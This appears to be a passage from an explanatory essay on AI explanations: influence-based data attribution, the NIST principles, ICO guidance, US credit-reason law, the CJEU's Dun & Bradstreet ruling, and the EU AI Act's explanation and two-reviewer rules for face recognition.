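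Sindlinger and colleagues removed whole groups of texts from the training data, such as all sentences in which a word like "himself" refers back to the subject. They compared a model trained without these sentences with one trained on everything, to confirm that the sentences had taught the model the pattern. Then they tested whether influence functions would identify the sentences. Across the grammatical patterns and facts they studied, the texts with high influence scores were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites other recent studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

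Texts that state a fact may also differ from those that most affect the model's answer. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) tested a model with 8 billion parameters and found that an ordinary word search was better than the paper's best influence method at finding texts that state a given fact. This may be partly because such texts tend to share words with the question. The texts that stated a fact and the texts that most influenced the answer overlapped more as models improved. But a user who asks where a model learned that Warsaw is the capital of Poland might get a document that states the fact but had little effect on the model, or an influential one that does not state it.

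## What do law and official guidance accept as an explanation?

Many laws and official guides treat access to the data behind a decision and an explanation of the reasoning as separate things, so a company that shows people only the data may be meeting one legal duty and neglecting another. The two are separate because people can use the data to correct a wrong date of birth, but can't argue that a decision was badly reasoned unless they know how the system got from the data to the result. A few rules are instead meant to stop a wrong result before anyone acts on it.

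### Evidence and accuracy in the NIST principles

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an explanation as "the evidence, support, or reasoning related to a system's output or process". A display of the inputs can easily meet this definition. For example, if a face-matching system outputs "same person", the two photographs it compared are evidence related to that output.

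They also satisfy the first of the four principles, which requires only evidence or reasons. Phillips and colleagues deliberately made it broad and included no test of quality. In an earlier paper on face recognition, Phillips and Przybocki wrote that the evidence need not "be correct, informative, or even make sense". In their example, a bank's system that recognises customers by their voices could meet the principle by simply reporting a confidence score or a measure of the recording's quality.

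The principle of explanation accuracy is much stricter, because it requires an explanation to describe the system's process correctly. Phillips and Przybocki imagine a system that identifies a car and explains that the object is the right size and has four wheels. This explanation is plausible but fails, because the system recognised the object by its resemblance to a car in its training data.

A bare pair of photographs fails too, because it gives no account of the process at all.

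A designer could reply that Phillips and colleagues allow simple explanations for some audiences, just as neuroscientists tell friends less about a discovery than they tell colleagues. A caption such as "The system found these two faces more similar than its threshold requires" would be accurate and may be all an officer in a hurry needs. But the description of the process would come from the caption, since the photographs only show which faces the system compared.

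Another of the principles is that systems should recognise cases they were not designed for. For example, a face matcher built for front-facing photos should decline to compare two profiles. The system is responsible for noticing the problem, even though an attentive user might also notice it from the display.

None of this is binding, because NIST does not regulate companies. Phillips and colleagues also accept that some AI systems may not need explanations.

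### Seeing the data in order to correct it

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), counts a display of the data as one type of explanation. Its *What goes into an explanation?* lists six types. The "data explanation" covers what data an organisation used in a particular decision and how, while the "rationale explanation" covers why the system reached its result. The other four concern responsibility, fairness, safety and performance, and impact.

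According to the ICO, a data explanation helps people challenge a decision if some of the data was wrong or irrelevant, or if the system did not take something important into account. A man flagged by a face matcher might see that the watchlist photograph shows his brother. To challenge the match, he mostly needs the two photographs, but the ICO also expects organisations to give the source of the data. Learning that the watchlist photograph came from an old social media account, for example, might give him further grounds to object.

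A rationale explanation lets people judge whether the reasoning was flawed, or work out how to get a better result next time. To provide one, an organisation has to find out which features and parameters mattered most and describe this in everyday language. Two photographs do not contain that information. Under the ICO's terms, people can therefore call an input display an explanation, but only as an answer to "what?".

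Organisations do not have to provide all six types of explanation every time. But if a person makes the final decision with the help of AI, the ICO also wants the organisation to explain how and why that person reached it. An officer who accepted a match would therefore have to give their own reasons.

The list of types comes from a longer guide, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI*. The guide sets out good practice and is not a statutory code, according to its *Part 2*. It is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that the law used to ban important decisions made entirely by computer, with narrow exceptions. The Act replaced that general ban with more permissive rules and safeguards, which have applied since 5 February 2026.

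The ICO has since consulted on new draft guidance about such decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026) reports that the draft advises against "overly-technical or complex explanations of algorithms or how code works". The law firm Burges Salmon, in *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026), expected a statutory code to follow later in 2026, under regulations that took effect in May.

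In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people access to data for much the same purpose. Credit reporting agencies collect records of people's debts and payments and sell them to lenders. The Act lets consumers see the information in their file and find out where it came from. If they dispute an entry, the agency has to investigate free of charge, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it cannot verify.

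This right works well for mistakes such as a stranger's unpaid loan. But a consumer may find that every entry is correct and still not know why a lender said no.

### What the Austrian credit case requires

A customer in Austria was worse off, because the explanation she received seemed to contradict the decision. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract costing €10 a month after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later gave the customer, whom the court papers call CK, a score that indicated very good credit, and told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her.

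The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not given this information to a person identified as CK. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough, and CK went to court again.

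The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information the company had to give CK. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data would have received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

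The Vienna court then asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, how to interpret the GDPR. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Because of the word "actually", a sensible account of some other calculation would not be enough. In the terms used for AI explanations, the Court requires an explanation to be faithful as well as plausible.

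The judges required this because people who don't understand the reasons behind an automated decision cannot fully use their GDPR rights to express their view of it and contest it. A company can't avoid the duty by pointing out that its system is complex.

However, the ruling does not entitle people to everything the expert listed. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A printout of a face recognition network would fail for the same reason.

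The Court suggested telling CK how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. Dun & Bradstreet might say, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. This is close to what counts as an explanation on Woodward's interventionist account. But the Court only held that the Vienna court "could" find such information sufficient for a credit profile like CK's. It did not require this kind of explanation or rule out others.

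In one sentence of the judgment, the Court requires the explanation to let people understand which of their personal data the system used. An input display does that, so the sentence might encourage defenders of such displays. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must also understand how the system used the data, but press releases are not binding.

The rest of the judgment leaves little room for this reading. Both the same sentence and the formal ruling at the end require a description of the procedure and principles. The Court of Justice also treats checking whether personal data are correct as a separate right, under a different part of the same GDPR article. Showing CK her date of birth and address would satisfy that right but not the duty to explain.

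The ruling is harder to apply to face recognition. Suppose a shop's doors stay locked whenever software matches a customer's face with a picture of a banned shoplifter, and this effect is serious enough for the ruling to apply. If the shop shows a customer the two photographs, she can object that they show different people. She still doesn't know the procedure, so the shop would also have to describe, at least briefly, how the software compares faces and what threshold it uses.

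The Court's suggestion about different data is also hard to apply to a photograph. A credit agency can change one entry, such as the length of time at an address, and recalculate the score, but a photograph has no such entries. The shop could edit the customer's nose or eyebrows, but Williford and colleagues found that most such edits did not change a face enough to affect the matcher's result. It could also test a second picture of her in better light and report that this one did not match. That would be easy to understand and would suggest that the first picture was the problem, but it would not identify which features of her face had raised the score.

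Dun & Bradstreet also argued that revealing more would give away a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. It also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access if a trade secret was at risk. A maker of face recognition software therefore can't refuse to explain a decision just by calling its method secret, although the person affected may never see the details.

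### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, a second statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has required American lenders that turn down an application to give the applicant their specific reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to name the principal reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

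The two statutes overlap a little. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that turns someone down because of a credit score must also disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it, usually no more than four.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, lenders must give their real reasons. A lender whose system marked an applicant down for the age of their car has to say so, even if the applicant cannot see what that has to do with repaying a loan. But the reasons can be very short. The lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived there for too short a time.

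Even from this brief reason, the applicant learns that length of residence counted against them, which an input display does not show. The application form already included length of residence among dozens of other entries, but it did not show which ones had counted against the applicant.

The commentary also describes two ways of choosing the principal reasons when a lender uses a points system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. In this invented example, an applicant needs 140 points to pass:

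| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 45 | 60 |
| Time in current job | 30 | 45 | 40 |
| Existing debt | 50 | 52 | 55 |
| Total | 120 | 142 | 155 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant is furthest behind on time in the current job (15 points), so that becomes the first reason. Compared with all applicants, the biggest gap is in income (20 points). Both answers are faithful to the points system, and the lender may use either method. The main reason therefore depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with, even when the system is simple enough to print on a card.

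A true reason may also be a poor guide to what the applicant should do. If this applicant stayed in the job long enough to earn 45 points for it, the total would rise to 135, and the lender would still refuse the application. The kind of information the Court of Justice suggested for CK would be more useful here, because the applicant would learn that they needed 20 more points and which changes would supply them.

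The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, said in circulars published in 2022 and 2023 that lenders using complex models must still give specific reasons, even if the models make the principal reasons harder to identify. Circulars are guidance that the bureau can withdraw, and it withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons would remain without the circulars because it comes from the Act and Regulation B.

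Neither statute gives the same rights to someone the police arrest after a false face match. Angela Lipps could have demanded specific reasons from a bank that refused her a loan, but these laws gave her no such right against the Fargo police.

### The right to explanation in the EU's AI Act

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers decisions that a computer makes alone, so it may not apply when a person looks at the system's output and then decides. But in a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

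The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out a right to an explanation of decisions made "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, so the right can apply even if a person had the final say. These systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

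Such a person can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. For a face match, the police might answer that software had flagged the man as a possible match, that an officer had compared the pictures and agreed, and that nobody had checked where he was at the time. The police could use the photographs to illustrate this answer, but the photographs alone would not be enough because they do not show what part the software played.

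However, Article 86 does not expressly require the police to explain how the software compared the two faces. Read narrowly, the right covers how an organisation used a system, so an organisation could satisfy it without knowing much about the model. The European consumer organisation BEUC would probably reject this reading. Its paper *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanation has to let people challenge AI decisions effectively. Somebody who suspects that the software mixes up people of their ethnic group would need to know more than who looked at what.

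EU or national law can also restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that these limits may reduce the right's practical effect, since it remains secondary to the GDPR.

It is not entirely clear when people can start using the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems. For the systems that Article 86 covers, these rules, including the one that classifies systems as high-risk, now start on 2 December 2027. An organisation could argue that until then, no system legally counts as high-risk and so nobody can use the right.

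For high-risk systems put on the market before the postponed rules start, the amended Act applies only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A bank could therefore keep using an unchanged 2026 credit scoring system and argue that Article 86 never applies to it, although the bank's customers might still have rights under the GDPR.

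### Two people check the match

An input display has a more natural role under Article 14(5) of the AI Act, which covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a wanted person from camera footage. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it, and they need to see the pictures to do so.

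Article 14(5) is a legal form of user validation, meant to prevent mistakes. The reviewers do not have to know how the software found the match, and the article does not call what they see an explanation.

The rule does not cover systems that only check whether people are who they claim to be, such as passport gates. EU or national law can also exempt police, border and asylum authorities on the grounds that a second check is disproportionate, so the rule might not apply where a false match does the most harm. It starts on 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026), as do the other main rules for these systems.

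How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each would wrongly accept 40 out of 100 false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 16 of the 100 (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). If both wrongly accept the same 40, the second reviewer prevents no errors. The real number is probably between 16 and 40, since experiments suggest that even people and software tend to get the same pairs wrong.

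The second check also rejects some correct matches. If each reviewer accepts 90% of the correct matches and their mistakes are again unrelated, both will accept only 81%. That loss may be acceptable when an arrest depends on the match.

The word "separately" should stop one reviewer from copying the other. But the AI Act allows the person operating the system to be one of the two, and Article 14(5) does not require anyone to hide the system's result. Both reviewers may know from the start that the system has reported a match, and may lean towards accepting it.

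The person in the photograph learns nothing from this check. If both reviewers accept a false match, that person may need to use Article 86 or another right of access to find out that face recognition contributed to the arrest.
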